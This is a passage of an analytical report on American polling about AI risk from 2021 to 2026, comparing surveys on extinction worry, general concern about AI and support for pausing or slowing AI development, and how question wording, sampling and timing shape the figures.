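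The length of the questionnaire is a more serious problem. In April 2026, the question about extinction was the last of thirty published questions. Before reaching it, people had considered up to ten possible harms from a list that included deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs, and had been asked whether AI might become conscious and whether they trusted it with decisions about deadly force. These earlier questions could make extinction seem more plausible, or they could make it seem far-fetched compared with problems that already exist.

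Two comparisons partly avoid this difficulty. The four later surveys share many of their questions, and worry rose across them, from 36% to 37%, 43% and then 45%. The second poll of April 2023 was also a longer survey that asked about a range of threats. The fall from that poll to December 2024 is also ten points, with a margin of error of 5.4. The format may have exaggerated the dip, but it is unlikely to have caused it.

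### How far the wording sets the level

Other polls produced both higher and lower figures than YouGov's. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, while 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. Two months later, an AI Policy Institute poll found that 76% of voters agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

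Polls differed widely on how likely people thought extinction was. YouGov's second poll of April 2023 found that 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, almost as many as were concerned about it. Rethink Priorities, which repeated YouGov's pause question that month, also asked about extinction within set periods and got much lower figures. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Most of its respondents also reported little or no worry about AI in their daily lives. Three years later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

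The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

| What people had to say | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is one of the three likeliest causes of human extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
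| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2026 | 45% |
| They are worried that AI could one day threaten the human race's existence | Monmouth, January 2023 | 55% |
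| AI poses risks to humanity | Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 61% |
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 76% |

The same person could give most of these answers without contradiction, so headline figures of 76% and 22% can both be accurate for the same public in the same year. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 5% would agree that AI "could" threaten humanity. She might well be concerned, since "concern" covers both how probable an outcome is and how bad it would be. But she would not call extinction likely, and she may leave AI out of her top three because she worries more about nuclear war and climate change.

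Quinnipiac's wording is softer than YouGov's, with "could potentially" instead of "will" and "threaten" instead of "cause the end". The answer options also seem to matter. The four answers in Quinnipiac's result add up to 98%, leaving 2% with no opinion, while 18% chose "not sure" in YouGov's April survey. Even if all of that 18% had said they were worried, YouGov's total would have been 63%, ten points below Quinnipiac's.

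In a March 2026 variant of the question, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, which was 45% a few weeks later. The gap is small enough to be chance, but as in the second April poll, people were more worried about the named danger than about the category it belongs to.

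None of these polls can be treated as a follow-up to another. Comparing YouGov's 46% from 2023 with Quinnipiac's 73% would suggest an enormous rise in worry, but most of that rise would come from differences in question wording.

### Liberals and conservatives part ways

Concern about AI ending humanity rose more among liberals than in the national total. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

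The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be noise, even for a small subgroup. In a survey of 1,100 people with 275 liberals, the margin of error for liberals would be about seven points. If liberals are a quarter of adults, their rise alone would add almost five points to the national total.

Other polls from 2023 also show that fear of AI was not then concentrated on the left. Business Insider reports that in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters thought AI posed risks to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that Democrats and Republicans were three points apart in the poll that produced the 76%. By March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending humanity. The gap was wider still on a broader question in September 2026, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks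 of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

One result points the other way. When YouGov asked in August 2025 for the top three causes of human extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. The limit of three choices probably explains this, since 56% of Democrats used one of theirs on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

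Polls from September 2026 call for some caution. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, wrote on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the previous week. Some of the warnings came from inside the industry, including one about the next ten years from an Anthropic safety researcher, reported in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared the next day, with a poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. These polls, including Quinnipiac's, were taken during an alarm, as YouGov's first one was. The 45% from April 2026 predates this alarm and is the better guide to how worried Americans were in an ordinary week.

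### Contrary signals

A cascade should break when people receive a contrary signal, and several came after 2023. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Three weeks later his vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that treated AI chiefly as a race for the United States to win.

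| Contrary signal | Date | Last reading before | First reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | 29 September 2024 | 43% (November 2023) | 36% (December 2024) |
| Repeal of the executive order | 20 January 2025 | 36% (December 2024) | 37% (March 2025) |
| Vance's speech in Paris | 11 February 2025 | 36% (December 2024) | 37% (March 2025) |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | 43% (June 2025) | 45% (April 2026) |

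The two signals from early 2025 are the most useful because YouGov polled fairly close before and after them. Within two months, the American government dropped its main policy on AI risk and, abroad, mocked people who worried about it, yet worry about extinction did not fall in YouGov's polls. The polls could have missed a drop of four points or less, but not one of 40 points, the smallest drop that one contrary report produces in the simplest cascade model.

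Worry fell around the time of the veto, but the veto is unlikely to have caused the drop. Newsom agreed in his veto message that the state should act before a catastrophe happened, so he was not dismissing the danger, and most Americans live outside California. The two readings are also a year apart, and that year included a presidential election and more use of chatbots without disaster. If single events had a large effect on worry, it should also have risen after October 2024, when Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics and used the attention to repeat his warnings about AI.

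Attributing the rise in worry in the spring of 2025 to *AI 2027* would be the same mistake. A group of forecasters published this widely read scenario, which has one ending in which AI kills everyone, that April, and by June worry was up six points. Some people may have read it and become more worried, but most respondents had surely never heard of it. With only seven readings in three years and news about AI almost every week, one can find a plausible event before any change, and the polls have no comparison group of similar people who missed the news.

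The signals of 2025 may also not have been contrary in the relevant sense, because they revealed much about what the new administration wanted and very little about whether AI was dangerous. People who distrusted Trump may even have taken his lack of interest as a reason to worry more, which would fit the rise among liberals. Conservatives had more reason to be reassured, since by September 2026 an administration they were more likely to trust had been telling them for a year and a half that the alarm was overdone. Yet their extinction worry that month was within a point of its 2023 level, though it could have dipped in between, as the national figure did.

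## General concern about AI in the Pew and Gallup series

Someone who dismisses the idea of human extinction may still dislike what AI is doing to jobs or privacy. Since 2021, Pew has asked more broadly whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In the six surveys listed in Pew Research Center (2026), concern jumped between December 2022 and August 2023 and has barely moved since.

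| Fieldwork | Respondents | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% | ±1.4 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% | ±1.4 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 38% | 11% | ±1.6 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 38% | 10% | ±1.6 |
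| 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% | ±1.8 |

The 2021 sample size comes from Retail Customer Experience's *Americans more concerned than excited about AI tech* (2022). Pew drew all six samples from its probability panel. It rotates the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" so that neither has the advantage of always coming first, and it puts the mixed answer last. Fewer people may choose the mixed answer because of its position, but this shouldn't affect the trend.

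Two small changes in Pew's method matter little. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence". Since August 2024, it has also interviewed a few people by telephone, but probably too few to change the total by more than about a percentage point.

### Where the 14 points came from

Between December 2022 and August 2023, the concerned group grew by 14 points, while the mixed group shrank by ten and the excited group by five. The share who gave no answer rose by one point. The margin of error for the difference between the two surveys is about two points, so the rise in concern is too large to be due to chance.

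New panel members can't explain the change either. Pew Research Center invited all 12,932 active members to the August survey, and only 571 of them had joined since December. At least 95% of August respondents had therefore been on the panel in December, and most had probably answered the question then too, so many individuals must have changed their minds.

Most of the people who switched to "more concerned" probably didn't change their views very much. Someone who felt equally concerned and excited in December could have switched by August after only a slight change of mood. The 14-point jump on this question could therefore come from a much smaller change in feeling than it suggests.

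Pew also asked how much people had heard about AI. The share who had heard a lot rose from 26% to 33% over the same eight months. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, the share who were mostly concerned rose from 31% in December to 47% among people who had heard a lot, and from about 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. If the only change had been more people joining the first group and adopting its outlook, national concern would have fallen slightly.

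If a cascade drove the rise in concern, concern should have risen most among the less informed, who have little evidence of their own and so more reason to follow others. It rose three points more among people who had heard a little about AI than among those who had heard a lot, but the margin of error for comparing the two increases is more than four points.

Awareness then kept growing, but concern did not. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share who had heard a lot about AI reached 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. If repetition alone made people worry, as in an availability cascade, concern should have grown too. But people may have been hearing less about AI's dangers and more about its use in homework and office software.

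### Gallup's question about harm and good

Gallup and Bentley University have surveyed Americans about business every year since 2022. Since 2023, they have asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share who said more harm than good fell by nine points in a year, stayed there the next year, and then rose almost all the way back.

| Survey | Respondents | More harm than good | Equal harm and good | More good than harm |
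|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 May 2023 | 5,458 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 29 April–6 May 2024 | 5,835 | 31% | 56% | 13% |
| 5–12 May 2025 | 3,007 | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| 2026 | – | 39% | 52% | 9% |

The figures come from Bentley-Gallup (2023), Gallup (2024), Gallup (2025) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The fall in 2024 was three times the margin of error for the difference between the surveys. If the 2026 survey was as precise as the 2025 one, the eight-point rise was about twice its margin of error.

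In January 2023, before GPT-4 and the open letter, the Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked nearly the same question as Gallup, and 41% expected more harm than good, close to Gallup's 40% in May. Monmouth had found 42% in 2015, and another company had found 39% in 1987. Monmouth used a small telephone sample and asked about AI that scientists might one day develop, so its figures are not strictly comparable with Gallup's. Still, a jump as large as the one Pew found would probably have been visible despite these differences. The share expecting more harm seems to have been around 40% before the alarm of 2023, and the low figures of 2024 and 2025 are the unusual ones.

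In contrast, Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens TechPulse Report reveals increased pessimism about AI's impact on everyday life* reports that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its negatives fell from 48% in 2021 to 38% in 2023. But this question measures optimism, and the share of excited respondents in Pew's surveys also fell over that period. People can lose enthusiasm for AI without deciding that it does more harm than good.

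### Why only one of the two series dipped

Differences in sampling are an unlikely explanation, because Gallup, like Pew, uses a probability panel, which it recruits through random telephone numbers and addresses. Timing doesn't explain much either, since concern would have had to drop before Gallup's survey in May 2024 and return before Pew's that August.

The wording of the questions is a better explanation. The best evidence is that when Pew asked its own panel about AI's effects, it got results close to Gallup's. In August 2024, Pew also asked about AI's impact on the country over the next 20 years, and 34% expected it to be negative, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2025). In February 2026, 40% of the panel thought AI would make society worse, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Gallup's figures for those two years were 31% and 39%.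 Pew changed its wording somewhat between the surveys, which may account for part of the six-point rise.

At least half the public chooses Gallup's middle answer, that AI does equal harm and good. Most of the people who stopped choosing "more harm" between 2023 and 2024 moved to that answer, as "more harm" fell nine points, "equal" rose six and "more good" rose three. These changes almost exactly reversed between 2025 and 2026. Someone who had found a chatbot useful for a year might well have moved from "more harm" to "equal" and still felt more concerned than excited about AI spreading further. In 2024, Pew found that 51% of adults were more concerned than excited, and Gallup found that 31% thought AI did more harm than good. If both polls were accurate, at least 20% of adults were more concerned than excited but didn't think AI did more harm than good.

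The same idea could explain why Pew's figure jumped in 2023 while the share expecting more harm in Gallup's poll stayed near 40%. Mildly uneasy people may have become mostly concerned without coming to expect more harm than good. The following year, some of those who had expected more harm may have softened their view but stayed concerned. To test this, a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions. YouGov's question about extinction also measures a stronger view than Pew's, and worry about extinction likewise dipped in 2024 and later recovered.

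Other answers in Gallup's surveys suggest that opinion did become less negative for a while. The share of respondents who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell slightly to 27% in 2026.

A question with no middle answer gives much higher figures for harm. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share choosing harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share choosing good fell from 38% to 34%. The level is not comparable with Gallup's, but the increase is similar. The rise on Pew's question about feelings was only two points over roughly the same year, within the margin of error.

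### Younger adults grew more worried and people in their fifties less

The national total in Pew's series hides large changes in opposite directions among age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
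| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, people aged 30 to 49 a third, and each of the older groups a little under a quarter, the changes across all age groups nearly cancel out. The youngest group would have added about 2.6 points to the national total and the 30–49 group 1.0, while people aged 50 to 64 would have subtracted 2.8 and the oldest group 0.5. An age difference of two decades used to matter a great deal on this question, and people aged 50 to 64 are now the least concerned.

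People aging into a new group explain little of this. About a fifth of the 50–64 group in 2026 were under 50 in 2023. If they kept the lower concern of their old group, they would have reduced the 50–64 group's figure by only about two points. About a quarter of under-30s in 2026 were too young for Pew's survey in 2023. Nearly all of them would have to be mostly concerned to produce a 13-point rise on their own.

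Gallup found a similar change among the young. The share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 27%, 36% and then 47% in 2026. This rise contributed to the recovery in Gallup's overall figure to 39%. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the share among older adults was about 42% in 2023 and had recovered only to about 37% by 2026. The increase among under-30s made up most of the difference.

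Worry about jobs could explain the change among young adults. McClain and Park report that 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. But this belief also became slightly more common among people aged 50 to 64, rising from 69% to 72%, while their general concern fell from 56% to 47%. Expecting job losses evidently doesn't by itself determine how people feel about AI. The older group may feel less exposed because many are close to retirement, though these surveys don't test that.

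### One jump, then three level years

A 14-point jump in eight months shows that many people did not have firm views about AI in December 2022, but not whether they were copying one another or responding to new evidence. Pew did not ask the question between December and August, so this series can't show whether concern rose before or after the open letter.

The polling from the next three years is harder to reconcile with fragility. People who had moved from "equally concerned and excited" to "more concerned" had made only a small shift, so if the cascade model described them, a little reassurance should have moved them back. The new administration dismissed AI safety in early 2025, but the Pew readings before and after differ by one point. Even Gallup's nine-point fall was far smaller than the simplest cascade model predicts, and it later reversed.

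The flat total is still weaker evidence of stable views than it appears, because opposite changes among younger and older adults happened to cancel out. If concern among younger adults had stayed at 42%, the 2026 total would have been between 49% and 50%, and the series would have looked like a slow decline. The changes within age groups also do not fit a cascade well. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by three, four and five points in successive surveys, with no sudden drop. Concern among younger adults rose mainly after 2024, well after the first alarm had faded from the news.

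In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked Americans whether AI had been made out to be a bigger or smaller deal than it really is. Only 21% chose bigger, while 36% chose smaller and another 36% thought the descriptions were about right. The question covered hopes as well as fears, but the answers suggest that most people didn't look back on the 2023 interest in AI as a fad.

### Concerned about what?

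Neither Pew nor Gallup mentions extinction in these questions, and most people who say they are concerned seem to be thinking of other things. In November 2021, Pew asked the 37% of adults who were mostly concerned to explain why in their own words. Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that 19% mentioned lost jobs, 16% privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 12% the loss of human connection. Only 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful, which is about 3% of all adults.

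In June 2025, after ChatGPT's release, Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% of the public who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. The most common answer, given by 27% of this group, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, and 17% mentioned the difficulty of controlling AI. Those who mentioned control make up about 10% of all adults, but some of them meant that lawmakers would be too slow.

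The specific dangers that worry people most are also familiar. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 78% were extremely or very concerned about AI being used to impersonate people and 70% about misuse of personal information, compared with 56% about lost jobs. Pew also asked a question closer to catastrophic risk, whether AI would cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years. Of the adults surveyed, 35% thought this extremely or very likely, but each had to decide what counted as major harm.

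The steady total in Pew's surveys is therefore a poor test of whether fear of extinction was fragile. Someone who stopped believing in 2024 that AI would end humanity, but still expected it to take jobs and spread fake videos, could have given Pew the same answer every year.

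## Support for pausing or slowing AI, and how much it depended on the wording

In March 2023, an open letter called for an AI pause of at least six months. On 3 April, YouGov told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". YouGov (2023) found that 69% supported a pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it, and 18% were not sure.

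Someone who had never thought about the subject would have learned from this question that a thousand well-placed people wanted a pause, but seen no opposing view. In the cascade model's terms, YouGov gave respondents a public signal just before asking them to decide. Some of the 69% may therefore have been deferring to the signatories.

### Three wordings, about 333 people each

YouGov checked this within days, in the split ballot it ran among 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April.

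- With no mention of the letter, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it.
- With the original wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it.
- A third version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits". With that wording, 60% supported a pause and 20% opposed it.

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least among the versions it tried. The groups were too small to support a much stronger conclusion. If they were equal, each had about 333 people, which gives a margin of error of 5.3 points for a result of 60% and about 7.5 points for the difference between two groups. Weighting increases these margins. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a June survey that used the same weighting targets, reports a standard deviation of 0.627 for its weights. That implies a design effect of about 1.39, which raises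 the margin for a difference to nearly nine points. Describing the letter may therefore have raised support by as much as 13 points or not at all, and adding the critics may have lowered it by up to ten.

Even these loose limits provide evidence about cascades. In the simplest model, one contrary report lowers support for a consensus by at least 40 points, and the sentence about critics clearly had a much smaller effect. Support also didn't depend heavily on hearing who else was worried, since most people backed a pause when the question named nobody. But this test is weak. Many respondents had probably already heard of the letter, so the short version could not remove that signal, and a single sentence from unnamed critics is easy to discount.

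Frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause under all three wordings. They were also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure. Familiarity with the tools seems to have helped people form an opinion, whether for or against a pause.

### Eight points lost in a week

Support under the original wording fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% a week later. The margin of error for this comparison is about six points after weighting, so chance alone probably did not cause the eight-point fall, though the true fall could have been as small as two points.

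Polling only citizens instead of all adults explains little of the difference. Even if every non-citizen supported a pause, leaving them out would lower support by only about three points.

Fading news is a more natural explanation, though later polls give some reason to doubt it. By the second poll the letter was at least nine days old, and its critics had had time to reply. Opposition rose by six points and uncertainty by only two, as one would expect if some people had heard the critics' case. Worry about extinction was 46% in both polls, so any cooling affected support for the proposal and not the fear behind it. YouGov asked 2,000 citizens the version without arguments again from 1 to 5 June, and found 56% in favour and 20% opposed. In late August it found 57% in favour and described the result as similar to those of April and June. If support had dropped eight points in one week because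 people were forgetting the letter, it should have fallen at least a little further over the next twenty weeks.

YouGov also moved the pause question, placing it after questions about nine ways humanity might end in the second poll. Thinking about extinction by AI should make a pause more attractive, but thinking about nuclear war and pandemics might make AI seem less urgent. Nobody tested which effect was stronger. The most likely explanation for the difference between the polls seems to be some mixture of chance, the new question order and the first replies to the letter. The 69% is best treated as a high estimate, obtained under favourable conditions.

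Fieldwork for the June poll began two days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, a second major public warning about AI. Yet support for a pause stayed where it had been in April. With margins of error of five or six points, these polls could have missed a modest rise.

### A neutral answer and a legal ban

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked its own version of the question in April. It suspected that YouGov's wording led respondents to give the answer they thought the pollster wanted (a demand effect), so its version mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and added that others disagreed. Of 2,444 adults, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

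Rethink Priorities attributes the lower support to its more neutral framing. The option to answer neutrally must also have drawn some people away from mild support, but it can't explain the whole difference. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause in this poll, compared with 75% in YouGov's version that mentioned critics. Opposition from fellow technology leaders may have swayed respondents more than opposition from unnamed "critics", which would fit the idea that trust in experts weakens when comparable experts disagree.

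The samples differed as well. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. It used a statistical model to estimate the opinion of each type of person and weighted the types to match the population. By its estimates, men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, the oldest group was the most supportive, and political identity made no clear difference.

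In July, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation, had YouGov ask voters about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". AI Impacts reports that 49% were in favour and 25% against. This was the lowest support in any of these polls, although AIPI had a stronger interest in a high figure than any other client.

| Poll in 2023 | What came with the question | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
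|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter, its fears and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| YouGov, 1–5 June | Nothing | 56% | 20% | 23% |
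| AIPI, 18–21 July | The words "legally enforced" | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| YouGov, late August | Nothing | 57% | 19% | about 23% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every row. About a fifth to a quarter of respondents would not take a side, and the size of the majority depended on exactly what the pollster proposed. Rethink Priorities itself warned that the topic was new to most people and that surveys might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot because they were asked.

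### What the AI Policy Institute asked

AIPI's best-known result comes from the same July poll of 1,001 voters. AIPI announced that 72% wanted to slow down the development of AI and 8% wanted to speed it up. AI Impacts, which lists the poll question by question, doesn't show those two figures together. It lists 82% for "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% for "We should speed up development", on a question voters answered after reading short arguments. On a second question, it lists 72% for slowing down and 12% for "more quickly" developing and deploying AI. Either AIPI combined figures from two questions or one of the two accounts has an error. In both accounts, about one voter in ten wanted AI to go faster.

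The same voters supported some kinds of slowing much more than others. While 82% wanted to go slowly and deliberately, 62% agreed that it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" (26% disagreed), and only 49% wanted a legally enforced pause. Because one sample answered all these questions, neither chance differences between samples nor a change in the news can explain the 33-point gap between the highest and lowest figures. Few people would object to acting "deliberately", and a law has drawbacks that a general preference for going slowly does not.

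AIPI's announcement also gives two figures for the share of voters who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, 83% in its opening lines and 86% in its list of findings. AI Impacts' breakdown shows that 86% is correct, with 28% of voters calling this extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. Without the "somewhat likely" group, the share would be 53%.

Support for regulation was broad in July. AIPI reported in a second announcement that 65% of voters supported requiring developers to show that advanced models were safe before releasing them, while 11% were opposed. Voters also favoured a plan for licences, safety evaluations and independent audits, by 64% to 13%. According to AI Impacts, they had read brief arguments before answering each of these two questions. Voters supported a new federal agency to regulate AI, by 56% to 14%.

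The institute's later polls in 2023 asked about other things. YouGov interviewed 1,118 voters for it from 2 to 6 September. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 71% thought AI's risks were greater than its benefits and that "we should err on the side of caution", while 29% thought too much caution would cost people those benefits. The two shares add up to 100%, so the published result includes no undecided voters. The first answer also combines two claims, and a voter might agree with only one of them. AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports from the same interviews that 73% would hold AI companies liable for harm their technology caused and that 64% wanted the government to create an organisation to audit AI.

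AI Impacts lists an October poll of 1,132 registered voters but gives no results. AIPI polled another 1,222 people on 13 December. Its *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* reports that after reading about the European Union's AI Act, which sets testing requirements for powerful models, 64% of respondents supported similar American rules. Respondents also agreed, by two to one, that the government should make sure companies don't go too fast.

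None of AIPI's September or December announcements repeats the July question about slowing down AI. The 72%, 71% and 64% figures come from three different questions, so AIPI's 2023 polls can't show whether support for slowing AI held up that year or dipped near the end.

Data for Progress, a polling organisation, asked the same question about regulation twice in 2023. In surveys published on 24 March and 9 September, it gave about 1,190 likely voters a neutral description of a dedicated federal agency to regulate AI. According to AI Impacts, 62% supported the agency and 27% opposed it both times. The first survey was published before the press had reported the open letter, so six months of warnings, statements and congressional interest had no visible effect on the answers to this question.

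Comparing different pollsters would have given the opposite impression, that the spring's alarm had raised support by 15 percentage points. In January, 55% of Monmouth's telephone sample favoured an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, and 41% opposed it. In April, Rethink Priorities asked about such an agency online in very similar words and found 70% in favour and 21% against.

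### Room in the middle

A choice between slowing AI down and speeding it up leaves out people who are content with its present pace. Public First (2023), a British polling company, gave a third option when it surveyed 2,052 American adults in March 2023. AI Impacts reports that 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. The survey appeared ten days before the open letter reached the press, which may partly explain the low figure for slowing.

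The Sentience Institute is a research group that studies attitudes to AI and other minds. In its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run after the release of GPT-4, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain.

The share who wanted AI development to slow down was 23 points lower in the AIMS survey than in AIPI's announced result, and the share who wanted it to speed up was about five points lower. Together, these differences nearly equal the 30% in the AIMS survey who thought the pace was fine. The two surveys differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of offering that option, but the comparison suggests that close to a third of AIPI's 72% might have accepted the existing pace if the question had allowed it.

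Some respondents to the AIMS survey also seem to have agreed too readily. Asked about support for government regulation that slows AI development, 71% were in favour, but 37% were opposed when the question was about opposition. Consistent answers could not add up to 108%, except by chance. Survey researchers call this tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content acquiescence. It would inflate any result that rests on agreement with a single sentence, such as AIPI's 62% for stopping or significantly slowing progress, and perhaps the 69% who supported a six-month pause in the AIMS survey.

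Including arguments in a poll question can move answers in either direction. Data for Progress's March survey gave likely voters one message in favour of slowing AI and one against, and 56% agreed with the first and 35% with the second. In other 2023 polls, the share who wanted faster development was rarely above 12%. Hearing a reason for speed seems to have made it acceptable to people who would not otherwise have asked for it. By contrast, the polling company Ipsos asked in April whether "unchecked development" or government regulation that slowed AI was the bigger risk, and 75% chose "unchecked development", a phrase that itself suggests danger.

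The effect of sponsorship is harder to find in the percentages. AIPI found less support for a pause than YouGov did in its own polling. AIPI's influence shows more in which results it put first. Its first announcement gave the 72% figure in the opening lines, whereas its second put support from "about half of voters" for a mandatory pause fifth in a list of six points. AI Impacts warns that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may also decide whether to publish a survey after seeing the results. Readers would then see too many surveys that favour the sponsor's cause, even if the sponsor conducted each one fairly.

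### The question of pace in 2026

By 2026 pollsters had largely stopped asking about a six-month pause and usually asked whether AI was moving too fast. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a January Fox News poll in which 59% of voters said AI was moving too quickly, 33% at the right pace and 6% too slowly. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist from 9 to 11 May, 71% said too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow. In a second YouGov (2026) poll for the magazine, from 29 May to 1 June, the shares were 65%, 22% and 1%.

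The share of people saying AI was too fast appears to have fallen six points in three weeks. The first poll had 1,549 respondents (The Economist/YouGov, 2026) and the second had 1,604 (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Each had a margin of error of 3.5 points, which gives a margin of 4.9 points for the difference between them. But the three shares add up to 100% in the first poll and only 88% in the second, so the second evidently counted about 12% who had no view. Among people with a view, 74% said too fast, slightly more than in the first poll, so the apparent fall came from how the two polls counted the undecided.

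The most recent poll is from the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In it, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 8 October 2026).

| Poll | Slow down, or too fast | Same pace, or about right | Speed up, or too slow | Too fast or slow down, among those with a view |
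|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | 33% | 39% | 11% | 40% |
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 60% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

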